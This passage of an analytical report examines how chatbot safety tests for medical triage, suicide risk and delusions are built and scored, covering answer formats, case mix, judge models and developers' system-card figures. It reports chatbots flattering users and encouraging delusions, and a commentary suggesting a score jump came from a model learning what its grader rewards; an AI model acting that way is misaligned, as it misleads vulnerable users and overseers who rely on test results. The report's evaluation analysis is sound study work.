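The variants again added little information, because 12 of the 14 vignettes triggered the banner in either all 16 variants or none. The 224 responses therefore amount to little more than 14 observations, which is too few to rank the risk categories. They still show that the safeguard was unreliable, because even one clearly dangerous message that never triggers the banner is a failure. The banner was also only part of the response. For the patient in the main test with an identified method, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours whether or not the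 banner appeared, and the physicians had accepted that level of urgency.

### The same emergencies in other formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Sydney researchers Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues asked how much of the 51.6% came from the format of the test. They used the reference variant of each of the 60 vignettes, which described a white man (or a patient of unstated race) with no misleading comment and no obstacle to care. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in their region, so they tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead.

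They tried four formats. The first was the original prompt, word for word. The second kept its wording but removed the answer instructions, so the models replied in free text. For the other two, they rewrote each vignette as an ordinary patient's message without changing the facts, and asked for free text in one and a single letter in the other. Two judge models converted the free-text answers into letters.

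The 51.6% comes from four vignettes, two versions of the asthma attack and two of ketoacidosis. The table shows how often the six models missed them. The free-text rates average the two judges' ratings.

| Format | Asthma missed | Ketoacidosis missed | All four vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 33% | 0% | 17% |
| Original wording, free text | 46% | 25% | 35% |
| Patient's message, free text | 69% | 31% | 50% |
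| Patient's message, answer by letter | 42% | 0% | 21% |

The 50% miss rate in free text resembles the original finding, but it overstates how alarming the answers were. The judges rated every miss C ("within 24–48 hours"). The models typically advised the asthma patient to be seen the same day, within hours. They told the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis to check glucose and ketones immediately, and to go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient could not measure them. These answers were rated C because the four-letter scale has no level for same-day care and Fraile Navarro and colleagues had instructed the judges to ignore conditional advice. A clinician who reviewed two of the answers considered both to be appropriate and safe.

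Free text can also make models look better. In an earlier experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested five models on their own asthma scenario. Three of the models recommended emergency care in every trial when they answered freely, but in only 0% to 24% of trials when they had to choose a letter. The other two recommended it every time in both formats. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers concluded from this experiment that natural conversation improves triage, but they now write that the evidence does not support this as a general claim.

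Over all 60 vignettes, the format made little difference. Accuracy was 81.8% with the original prompt and 78.7% when the models answered patients' messages in free text. The four emergencies are one fifteenth of the set, so a rise in their miss rate from 17% to 50% lowers overall accuracy by only 2.2 percentage points.

In the original data, ChatGPT Health missed only one of the four reference vignettes. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider this 25%, rather than the 51.6%, the fair comparison for their own results, because both cover the same variants. But the 25% is based on four answers, and one of them was unusual. ChatGPT Health got the symptom-only asthma attack right in the reference variant but missed it in the other 15. The 25% therefore probably makes ChatGPT Health look better than it was. Variants can matter more for other models. Claude Opus 4.6 sent the patient with symptoms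 of ketoacidosis to the emergency department in all eight variants without a misleading comment, but in only one of the eight with one.

The replication has other limits. Each format produced new answers, so the researchers cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. Their main statistical tests did not account for the clustering of responses within scenarios, which they plan to correct in a later version. A single clinician checked a small sample of the answers and disagreed with the original physicians' label for the asthma attack.

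### Format and mix are separate errors

The mix of cases determines how much each condition's miss rate counts toward the average, and the format changes the miss rates themselves. On these four vignettes, the two had effects of similar size. With the original prompt, the six models' miss rate was 33% for asthma and zero for ketoacidosis. The asthma rate rose to 69% when the models answered a patient's message in free text.

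The two errors need different remedies. If researchers publish the miss rate for each scenario, a reader who knows how common each kind of emergency is among users can reweight the average. Correcting an unrealistic format requires a new test, because reweighting can't show how a model would have answered in free text. Fixing one error leaves the other in place. A realistic conversation with the same asthma patient still covers only one kind of emergency, and requiring single-letter answers can misrepresent the model's advice even when the test includes a well-balanced set of emergencies.

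The effect of format also differs between sets of cases. When Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the letters with a one-sentence recommendation, the share of psychiatric emergencies that the chatbots sent for immediate assessment rose only slightly, from 94.4% to 96.2%.

### Replies from OpenAI and the original authors

OpenAI objected mainly to the study's format. Spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". As Medical Economics reported, the company argued that people use ChatGPT Health in conversations where they can answer follow-up questions and add context. OpenAI also told Gizmodo that safety improvements for sensitive situations were still to come.

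Ramaswamy and colleagues had already answered some of these objections during peer review. They said that a forced choice made the scoring reproducible, and they added a limitation saying an open conversation might produce more qualified advice. They also argued that a chatbot that misses emergencies when given clear clinical information is unlikely to do better with the incomplete information real users provide. The Sydney experiment does not settle this, because its rewritten messages kept all the original facts. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged that the small number of emergencies made their estimate imprecise, but maintained that the failures were unambiguous and potentially harmful.

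Mahmud Omar and Eyal Klang, who worked on the original study, later helped run the same 960 prompts on OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found that the tool missed 12.5% of the emergencies. The rate was 25% when the prompt gave only symptoms and zero when it included findings. Both products answered the same cases in the same format, so neither the case mix nor the format can explain the gap between OpenEvidence's 12.5% and ChatGPT Health's 51.6%. But the comparison covers only asthma and ketoacidosis, and the results could differ for other emergencies.

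Fraile Navarro and colleagues agree with OpenAI that triage is a conversation. In their test, 60% of the free-text answers made emergency care conditional on information the model did not have, and 37% included a question for the patient. They propose a test over several turns in which researchers write the patient's replies in advance, so a model can get information about breathing or blood sugar before it gives its final advice.

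## Suicide-risk tests that cover several levels of risk

The ChatGPT Health study had only seven scenarios about suicidal ideation, too few to compare how the crisis banner performed at different levels of risk. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 2,044 messages. The set covers six kinds of mental health crisis but does not separate mild from severe cases within each kind.

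### Twelve datasets combined into one

The messages came from 12 public datasets on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. Some contain counseling transcripts or posts from support forums, and others contain synthetic conversations. After removing duplicates and incomplete entries, the team had 239,606 messages and drew the test set from them at random. When a source contained a whole conversation, the team kept only the user's side and joined it into a single message.

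GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted the messages into categories. Five models then answered each message three times, and GPT-4o mini scored the answers from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). It used a rubric written by a group that included psychologists, practitioners and academics with personal experience of mental health problems. The table gives the percentage of answers that scored 1.

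| Category | Messages | GPT-5 nano | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-4o mini | Llama 4 Scout | Grok 4 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal ideation | 380 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| Anxiety crisis | 177 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-harm | 139 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 17.5 |
| Substance abuse or withdrawal | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Violent thoughts | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Risk-taking behaviors | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.0 |
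| No crisis | 1,231 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| All messages | 2,044 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.8 |

All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current chatbots. They are more useful for showing how the mix of messages affects an average. Excluding the six in ten messages that show no crisis would raise Grok 4 Fast's rate of harmful responses from 2.8% to 6.4%.

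GPT-4o mini gave slightly fewer harmful answers than DeepSeek V3.2 overall (29 against 31, out of 6,132 each) but more to messages that showed a crisis (25 against 19, out of 2,439). These differences are too small to establish which model is safer, but they show how an average can favor the model that does worse with people in crisis. The average also mixes two kinds of failure, because an answer to a no-crisis message can score 1 for wrongly assuming a crisis and frightening the user.

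The mean score is even more misleading than the average harmful rate. Grok 4 Fast had a higher mean score than GPT-4o mini (4.75 versus 4.55), although it gave about six times as many harmful answers. GPT-4o mini often answered disclosures of suicidal thoughts with a stock apology and a suggestion to see a professional. Such answers count as partially appropriate under the rubric, so they lowered its mean score without adding to its harmful rate.

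Suicidal ideation accounts for 19% of Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues' test set, compared with 0.4% of the consumer health questions that Rajkomar and colleagues counted. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues write that their mix of messages mirrors real-world prevalence, but it more likely reflects the datasets they combined, one of which consists of about 66,000 entries on suicidal ideation.

The categories also separate messages by type of crisis rather than level of risk. A passive wish to be dead and an explicit plan both count as suicidal ideation, so the results cannot show whether the models did worse as the danger grew. Every model gave harmful answers more often to messages about self-harm, defined here as injury without any intention to die, than to messages about suicidal ideation. The gap is large only for Grok 4 Fast, but it is a reason not to assume that models always handle the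 gravest category worst.

Some of the other figures are weakly supported. Grok 4 Fast's 14% for risk-taking behaviors comes from eight answers to at most eight of the 19 messages. The perfect results for anxiety crises may partly reflect uncertain labels. Four experts labeled a separate sample of 206 messages, and when one of them chose "anxiety crisis", another chose "no crisis" about half the time. They rarely confused suicidal ideation or self-harm with anything else.

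### Indirect messages

Some people in crisis do not say how they feel but ask a factual question whose answer could help them hurt themselves. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues report that all five models had trouble with such indirect messages. The models were more likely to give a neutral, factual answer, even though a model could label the same message as a sign of crisis when asked to classify it. If so, the models can recognize the danger but fail to respond to it properly.

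The evidence for this is a set of examples, because the researchers did not label the messages by how indirect they were. Many of the harmful answers may have been responses to indirect questions, but calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many indirect questions received good answers. The data are public, so another team could label the 813 crisis messages as direct or indirect and compare the failure rates.

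### Thirty questions at five levels of risk

McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) varied the level of risk in *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*. Clinicians sorted 30 hypothetical questions about suicide into five levels, from very low to very high risk. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each answered every question 100 times, for a total of 9,000 responses. The researchers recorded whether each response answered the question directly.

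ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, while ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini never directly answered the very-high-risk ones. Between those extremes, the level of risk made no clear difference to whether a chatbot answered directly. Claude was more likely than ChatGPT to answer directly, and Gemini was much less likely.

ChatGPT and Claude would have scored perfectly on a test with only very-low-risk and very-high-risk questions. This is the classic form of spectrum bias. A developer could avoid it by adding questions from the middle three risk levels, but clinicians are most likely to disagree about the right responses to those questions.

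Repeating each question 100 times shows whether a chatbot gives the same kind of answer each time but, like the variants in the ChatGPT Health study, does not add new questions. The 30 questions cover five risk levels, an average of six per level, and different questions might have produced a different pattern.

The risk levels also describe the question, not the person asking it. Someone who has a suicide plan and intends to act on it may ask a question that clinicians would consider low-risk, and a student may ask a high-risk question for an essay. McBain and colleagues therefore measured how chatbots respond to dangerous requests, which is only part of how they respond to severely ill people.

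### How VERA-MH works

VERA-MH, the open-source evaluation from the first section, varies the user's level of risk instead. Clinicians set the mix of risk levels, and Belli and colleagues then assigned the personas' other characteristics at random and independently of one another, including age, social isolation, history of suicidal thoughts and how openly the person discloses them. This should produce some high-risk personas who reveal very little, which designers could easily leave out if they wrote each persona from scratch. Language models drafted short biographies and sample phrases, and clinicians checked them.

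Next, a language model plays each persona in a conversation with the chatbot. Early simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues therefore told the model to match its style to the persona and to end the conversation if the chatbot had nothing more to offer. Many simulated users now leave in apparent frustration. The evaluation covers only the chatbot's text, so a banner like the one in ChatGPT Health would not count in the chatbot's favor.

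The judge model then answers the rubric's questions one at a time, starting with the most serious failures. Most questions are about whether the chatbot did something harmful or neglected something important. A "yes" determines the rating for that dimension, and the judge moves on to the next dimension. A chatbot earns the best rating only if the judge finds none of the listed failures, so one serious mistake outweighs an otherwise good conversation.

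For each of the five dimensions, VERA-MH reports the share of conversations that received each rating, excluding those in which the dimension was not relevant. It does not combine the ratings into a single score. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting 20 numbers make chatbots harder to compare, but separate reporting keeps a strength in one dimension from hiding a weakness in another.

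### Results by dimension but not by level of risk

Bentley and colleagues reported detailed results for an early version with ten personas. Clinicians and a judge model graded the same 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The table shows how often the clinicians and the judge gave the worst rating, "high potential for harm". It also shows how closely the judge agreed with the clinicians' consensus across all the ratings, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

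| Dimension | Worst rating from clinicians | Worst rating from judge (GPT-4o) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects potential risk | 1.5% | 0% | 0.83 |
| Confirms risk | 53.7% | 50.0% | 0.75 |
| Guides to human care | 49.6% | 55.6% | 0.69 |
| Supportive conversation | 0.7% | 0% | 0.91 |
| Follows AI boundaries | 13.7% | 3.3% | 0.56 |

The chatbots nearly always noticed that something might be wrong. But in about half of the clinicians' ratings, they never established whether the user was safe or having suicidal thoughts. They failed to guide the user to human care about as often, most commonly by not naming a specific 24-hour crisis service. K-Bench also found that chatbots were better at recognizing a danger than at exploring it.

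Belli and colleagues ran the current version on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4. They report each model's ratings by dimension but not by the personas' level of risk. Each figure is therefore an average over all the levels, so two models could have identical results while failing different users, like chatbots A and B in the first section.

Every conversation starts from a persona with a known level of risk, so Belli and colleagues could publish the breakdown without running any new tests, though it would be fairly imprecise. The recommended 200 conversations include 60 with high-risk personas. If a chatbot failed in 20% of those, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 32%. If a third of the 60 involved personas who disclose little, the interval for that group at the same failure rate would run from about 8% to 42%. The true intervals would be wider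 because each persona appears in two conversations. A reliable comparison between open and guarded high-risk users would need many more personas of both kinds.

The rule for setting conversations aside could also hide failures with guarded users. If a high-risk persona reveals almost nothing, the chatbot does not ask, and the judge finds no sign of risk in the transcript, the judge marks the conversation as not relevant, which excludes it from the results instead of counting it as a failure. Belli and colleagues mention a related case, in which the chatbot detects a possible risk but the user denies having suicidal thoughts, so the dimension on human care no longer applies. A persona who conceals a plan might also deny having suicidal thoughts.

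Anyone running VERA-MH could check for this by comparing the share of conversations the judge marks as not relevant with the share of personas that have no risk, which is only 10%. If the first share is much higher, the judge must be setting aside some conversations in which the user was supposed to be at risk. The tester could then look up those personas. Some will be simulated users who failed to play their part, but others may be users the chatbot should have drawn out.

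### A judge validated mostly on clear cases

The judge's accuracy also depends on the cases in its validation study. GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, and the other three judge models that Bentley and colleagues tested scored between 0.77 and 0.82. These figures are averages over all the conversations in the study, and they are about as high as the agreement among the clinicians themselves.

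A preprint of the study by Bentley and colleagues gives the agreement for each level of risk. The clinicians rated risk as low if the user had only passive suicidal thoughts, high if the user had active thoughts but no concrete plan or clear intention to act soon, and imminent if the user had a plan, the means and an intention to act within about a day.

| User's risk, as rated by clinicians | Agreement between judge and clinicians | 95% confidence interval |
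|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.08 to 0.54 |
| Low | 0.83 | 0.75 to 0.90 |
| High | 0.77 | 0.68 to 0.84 |
| Imminent | 0.90 | 0.81 to 0.97 |

The low figure for users without risk comes from only nine conversations. Among users at risk, the judge did at least as well on the most severe cases as on the milder ones, so these results do not support a general worry that judges fail when the risk is highest.

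In the published paper, Bentley and colleagues report that agreement was stronger when users disclosed a lot than when they disclosed less, though they urge caution because the groups were small. Clinicians assigned the risk levels in the table from the transcripts alone, so the "imminent" group contains only users whose danger was apparent to a careful reader. The agreement of 0.90 for that group therefore doesn't cover users who concealed their danger.

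In the validation study, clinicians also judged that a chatbot had missed signs of risk in only four of their 270 ratings on detection. The agreement of 0.83 on detection therefore comes almost entirely from conversations in which the chatbot noticed the signs, and it provides little evidence about whether the judge would catch a chatbot that missed them. This is spectrum bias in the judge's validation, and it arose because the chatbots were too good at detection to provide enough bad examples. Evaluators could add conversations with weaker chatbots or write some bad responses themselves.

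Errors by the judge can also make a chatbot's weakness with one group of users look smaller than it is. The failure rate that an evaluation reports depends on the chatbot's true failure rate and on the judge's sensitivity and specificity:

reported failure rate = (true failure rate × sensitivity) + ((1 − true failure rate) × (1 − specificity))

Suppose a chatbot fails in 10% of conversations when the danger is explicit and in 40% when it is concealed. The judge never marks a good response as bad, but it catches 95% of bad responses in explicit cases and only 60% in concealed ones. The evaluation would report failure rates of 9.5% and 24%. The measured gap would be 14.5 percentage points instead of the true 30, and a reader might underestimate the effect of concealment. If nine in ten of the bad responses in the validation study came from explicit cases, the judge's overall sensitivity would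 still look high, at 91.5%.

The range of chatbots matters as well as the range of users. GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians' consensus most closely when grading its own conversations (0.92) and least closely when grading Gemini 3's (0.71). Self-preference could explain part of this, but the clinicians also agreed with one another most when rating GPT-4o. They had noticed in practice sessions that chatbots with longer, more varied answers were harder to rate consistently. A judge validated on older chatbots with simple answers may be less reliable with newer ones, and three of the four models in Belli and colleagues' results were not in the validation study.

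The journal version of *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) adds a comparison of its judge, GPT-4o mini, with two human raters. The judge's score was within one point of a human's 84% of the time, while the two humans were within one point of each other 95% of the time. On a five-point scale, "within one point" is a lenient standard. Nearly all the answers in the main test scored close to the maximum. If the validation sample was similar, a judge that gave every answer a 4 or a 5 would have agreed well with the humans without recognizing any harmful answers.

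Evaluators should therefore report a judge's sensitivity to bad responses separately for explicit and concealed cases, for both suicide risk and psychosis. Precise estimates require many bad responses in each group. Bentley and colleagues had 106 worst-category ratings in the clinicians' consensus, and the best judge's sensitivity of 84.9% still has a 95% confidence interval of about 77% to 91%. With 20 such ratings from concealed cases, the interval would be more than twice as wide.

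Concealed cases also need a better reference standard than a clinician's reading of the transcript, since the clinician may miss the same signs as the judge. Simulated conversations offer one, because the designers know what the persona was hiding. Clinicians could rate each conversation first without that information and then with it. Where their rating changed, a judge that agreed with the first rating might be wrong.

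## OpenAI and Anthropic scores on ordinary and difficult conversations

The designers of a simulated test can include as many severe cases as they like. OpenAI and Anthropic can also draw test cases from real conversations with their chatbots, but very few of those involve anyone who is severely ill. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

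### How many severe cases a random sample contains

The table shows what these estimates imply for a team that samples users at random and reads everything they wrote that week.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicidal planning or intent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Expected cases among 1,000 users | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Chance that 1,000 users include no case | 50% | 22% |
| Users needed for 100 expected cases | 143,000 | 67,000 |

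A sample of 1,000 users has about an even chance of including nobody with signs of psychosis or mania. Sampling single messages is even less efficient, because only 0.01% of messages show such signs. Finding 100 of them would take about a million messages.

OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially because small differences in how it measures such rare events have a large effect on the result. Suppose 0.07% is the share of users its detection system flagged. If the system wrongly flags 0.05% of healthy users, the true share is about 0.02%, and a sample would need about 500,000 users to include 100 cases. If it flags no healthy users but misses half the real cases, the true share is 0.14%, and about 71,000 users would be enough.

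Even a perfect result on a small number of cases proves little. If a chatbot fails each case with probability p, its chance of passing all n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an approximation that statisticians call the rule of three:

95% upper limit on the failure rate, after no failures in n cases ≈ 3 / n

A chatbot that handles 100 psychosis cases without a failure could still be failing 3% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 cases without a failure, and finding that many would take a random sample of about 429,000 users. These figures rely on an approximation that is inaccurate for very small samples. The exact upper limit after one case and no failures is a failure rate of 95%.

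### Test sets built from likely failures

OpenAI also tests its models before release on conversations chosen because they are likely to produce a bad response, since easier tests soon stop being informative. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for example, the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 both score 99.4% on self-harm requests that combine text and images, so those scores cannot show whether the October update helped.

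Scores improved substantially on the more difficult sets. In the table, "compliance" is the share of responses that an automated grader found consistent with OpenAI's written guide to desired behavior. The third column expresses the change in compliance as a reduction in undesired responses, for comparison with the reductions OpenAI reported for production traffic and for clinicians' ratings.

| Area | Compliance, August to October | Reduction on the automated test | Reduction in production traffic | Reduction in clinicians' ratings |
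|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% to 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% to 97% | 94% | 80% | 42% |

OpenAI says that the error rates on its tests do not represent average production traffic. It built the psychosis set around cases that its existing models handled poorly, so the August model's 73% failure rate on that set does not mean that it mishandled 73% of users with psychosis. The true rate cannot be calculated from the production figures either, because OpenAI published only the relative change. The 65% reduction it reported could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. That figure also covers only the conversations that OpenAI's systems detected.

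The clinicians, who found smaller reductions, compared the October model with GPT-4o, an older model, while the other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5. Disagreement among the clinicians may also have shrunk the measured improvement. Pairs of experts agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Two raters who are each right 85% of the time, and who make their mistakes independently, would agree about 75% of the time. If the true rate of undesired responses fell from 40% to 10%, a 75% reduction, such raters would report a fall from 43% to 22%, a 49% reduction.

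### Why these sets favor the newer model

Choosing cases that an old model failed gives its successor an advantage even if the two models are equally good. Suppose two models each fail 100 of the same 1,000 severe conversations, including 30 that both fail.

| Test set | Old model passes | New model passes |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 conversations | 90% | 90% |
| The 100 that the old model failed | 0% | 70% |
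| The 100 that the new model failed | 70% | 0% |

A developer who tests both models on the old model's failures will measure an improvement of 70 percentage points even though the new model is no better. The set leaves out the 70 conversations that the old model passed and the new one fails, so it cannot reveal any new weakness. Part of the effect is chance, because chatbots give varying answers to the same message and a model that failed once may pass on a second attempt. That could be one reason the August model scored 27% on the psychosis set instead of zero.

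OpenAI's results fit this explanation but do not prove it. The psychosis and emotional reliance sets were new in October, and the reduction on both was larger than in production traffic. The addendum also gives results for two self-harm sets that predate the August model. Compliance rose from 87.4% to 93.3% for messages about self-harm intent and from 80.5% to 89.0% for requests for instructions, so undesired responses fell by 47% and 44%. OpenAI had deliberately made these older sets difficult too, but it probably built them around the failures of models before August's.

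*AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a critical commentary on the announcement, offers another explanation, that the jump from 27% to 92% looks like overfitting or training on the test. OpenAI's own account allows for a milder version, because the company uses the same written guides to teach its models and to track their performance. A model can therefore learn what the grader rewards without having seen the test conversations. Selection and training could both have contributed, and the published figures don't show how much each did. The production figures suggest that the improvement was real, because a 65% reduction measured in production traffic cannot result from OpenAI's choice of test cases.

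Difficult conversations are also selected by the model's failures, regardless of how ill the user is. This would exclude a person in florid psychosis whom the model handles well and include a mildly confused one whom it handles badly. OpenAI's psychosis set combines psychosis and mania with isolated delusions, which the company considers less severe, and gives one score for all of them. If a fifth of the cases involved psychosis or mania, the October model's overall score of 92.6% would be compatible with any pass rate from 63% to 100% on those cases. Selecting difficult conversations therefore replaces one unknown mix of mild and severe cases with another, though it provides enough failures to study, which a random sample would not.

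### Anthropic's three tests of conversations about suicide

In December 2025 Anthropic published results from three tests of how its Claude models respond to people who mention suicide or self-harm. The first uses single synthetic messages, including clearly concerning ones such as requests from users in crisis. The second uses longer conversations in which the user gradually reveals more. This test checks, among other things, whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing.

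For the third test, Anthropic took real conversations that users had shared through a feedback button and had Claude continue them from the middle. Older Claude models had written the earlier replies, some of which were inappropriate. The new model treats those replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder for it to respond differently.

| Appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
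|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Longer conversations | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing a real, troubled conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 looks nearly as safe as its successors on single messages, but it fails about three times as often as Opus 4.5 on longer conversations and about seven times as often on the real conversations. Someone who compared the two models using only the first row would miss most of this difference.

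According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report that accompanied the model, the company first published a score of 70% for Opus 4.5 on the third test and later corrected it to 91%. The 70% came from an earlier version of Opus 4.5.

### Delusions and sycophancy

Anthropic's December results include no comparable scores for psychosis or mania. The closest are its tests of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, which can reinforce a delusion. In an automated audit, one Claude model plays out a worrying scenario with the model under test over dozens of exchanges, and a judge model grades the transcript. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of user delusions, where lower is better. These are relative scores, so they do not show how often any model encouraged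 a delusion.

When the same models had to continue real conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time, compared with 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 37% for Haiku 4.5. Anthropic attributes the low scores to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and had reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5.

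The two results seem contradictory because they measure different abilities. The audit starts a new conversation, so a model does well if it never starts flattering the user. The second test starts when the model may already have flattered the user, and measures whether it reverses course. The second test is closer to the situation of a person who has developed a delusion over weeks with a chatbot's encouragement, and whose chatbot is then updated.

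The 10% is still hard to interpret. Anthropic apparently filtered the conversations in its suicide test for inappropriate responses, but for this test it used a broad set of older conversations without that filter. Some of them may have contained nothing to correct, so even an ideal model might score well below 100%. Haiku 4.5's score suggests that at least 37% of them needed correcting, unless some of its corrections were unwarranted. Anthropic also did not select the conversations for signs of illness, so 10% is not a success rate with people who have delusions.

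### Length, selection and severity

The three suicide tests differ in several ways at once, but they don't clearly progress from mild cases to severe ones. The single messages in the table already involve clear risk, while the longer conversations vary in severity and urgency and so may well include milder cases.

Length alone would lower the scores. A longer conversation gives the model more chances to make a mistake, and Anthropic's later system cards count a conversation as a success only if the model behaves appropriately throughout. If each reply had the same independent chance of being appropriate, then:

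conversation pass rate = (pass rate per reply)^(number of replies)

If each reply passed at the single-message rate, Opus 4.5 would score 87% on ten-reply conversations and Opus 4.1 would score 75%. The actual scores were 86% and 56%. Ten replies is only an assumption, but no single number fits both models. Twenty would give Opus 4.1 57%, close to its actual score, but would give Opus 4.5 only 75%. Length could therefore explain all of Opus 4.5's decline, but Opus 4.1 must have had some further difficulty. Anthropic thinks the newer models improved partly because they can acknowledge a user's beliefs without reinforcing them, a skill that matters little in a single reply.

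The criteria also differ. The longer test requires the model to ask questions, and K-Bench and VERA-MH both found that chatbots are much worse at exploring a risk than at noticing it. A model could therefore lose points on the longer test for exploring risks poorly, even if the users are no more ill than those in the shorter test.

The way Anthropic selected the conversations probably explains much of the third row. It drew them from older models, and its description of the sycophancy test implies that it had filtered the suicide conversations for poor responses. That puts Opus 4.1 at a disadvantage if it shares its predecessors' weaknesses. Opus 4.5 did slightly better on this test than on the longer simulated conversations, which would be odd if each test were simply harder than the last.

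OpenAI has also reported high scores on some long conversations. It built a set of long, difficult conversations from real scenarios in which its models were likely to fail, and estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable, compared with 91% on its general set of difficult suicide and self-harm conversations. The chart accompanying the estimate covers conversations in which the user asks for instructions for suicide or self-harm. Such a request makes the danger explicit, however long the conversation has lasted, so the result provides little evidence of how the models respond to users who reveal their intentions slowly.

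Independent testing also suggests that explicitness affects scores. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on research by Mpathic, a Seattle company. Its suicide test consists of 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns, designed by 50 licensed clinicians. The leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation. To separate these factors, a developer would have to vary one at a time, for example by keeping the simulated user, level of risk and disclosure the same in conversations of 2, 10 and 30 turns.

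### Anthropic's tests in 2026

Anthropic has kept the first two suicide tests in its system cards, but changes in grading make the scores hard to compare over time. An independent online summary (*Section 8*) of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview gives Opus 4.6 64% on longer conversations, compared with 82% in February. The summary mentions updated graders that check for crisis referrals and how the model presents its role as an AI.

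| Published | Model | Single messages | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 99.75% | 82% (± 11) |
| April 2026 | Opus 4.6, updated graders | n/a | 64% |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | n/a | 94% |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 without a system prompt | 99.30% | 60% (± 14) |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 on claude.ai | 100% | 94% (± 7) |

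Much of the apparent decline and recovery in Claude's safety in the last column could come from changes in the test. The last two rows are easier to compare because they show one model on one test. Fable 5.1's failure rate on longer conversations fell from 40% to 6% with the system prompt that Anthropic uses on claude.ai, its consumer site. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before every conversation.

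Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 encourages developers who build products on the model to add comparable safeguards. Without them, a person in crisis who uses one of those products may get the model that scored 60%. Neither score includes Anthropic's additional production safeguards, so both could understate how well people on claude.ai are protected. The December 2025 scores likewise came from models without a system prompt.

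The longer test includes only about 50 conversations, based on its margin of error of 14 points around a score of 60%. The February margins correspond to about the same number. By the rule of three, a model that passes all 50 could still have a failure rate of up to 6%. The 100% score of an earlier model, Fable 5, on claude.ai therefore does not establish that it was safer than Fable 5.1, which scored 94%, or about three failures.

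The 50 conversations may also be less varied than they appear. For each test case, Anthropic's policy experts specify a simulated user's persona, objectives and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 then writes the user's messages. In a new test on political influence operations, Anthropic generated ten conversations from each specification. If it did the same for suicide and self-harm, the test would include only about five simulated users, and its margins of error would be too narrow for the same reason as in the asthma and ketoacidosis cases in the ChatGPT Health study.

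Anthropic does not report the scores by users' level of risk, but its experts' comments suggest what the failures looked like. Fable 5.1 asked users directly about suicidal thoughts more often than its predecessor had. It also tended to validate self-harm as a way of coping, and sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help. These validating statements always appeared in responses that discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human support. A failure on this test can therefore be much less serious than a dangerous answer, and the overall rate does not distinguish the two.

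The card's mental health section covers suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. It has no test for psychosis or mania, and it does not repeat a test that Anthropic reported in February, which used real troubled conversations. Opus 4.6 had the best score in that test, but its lead over Opus 4.5 was within the margin of error.

### OpenAI's tests in 2026

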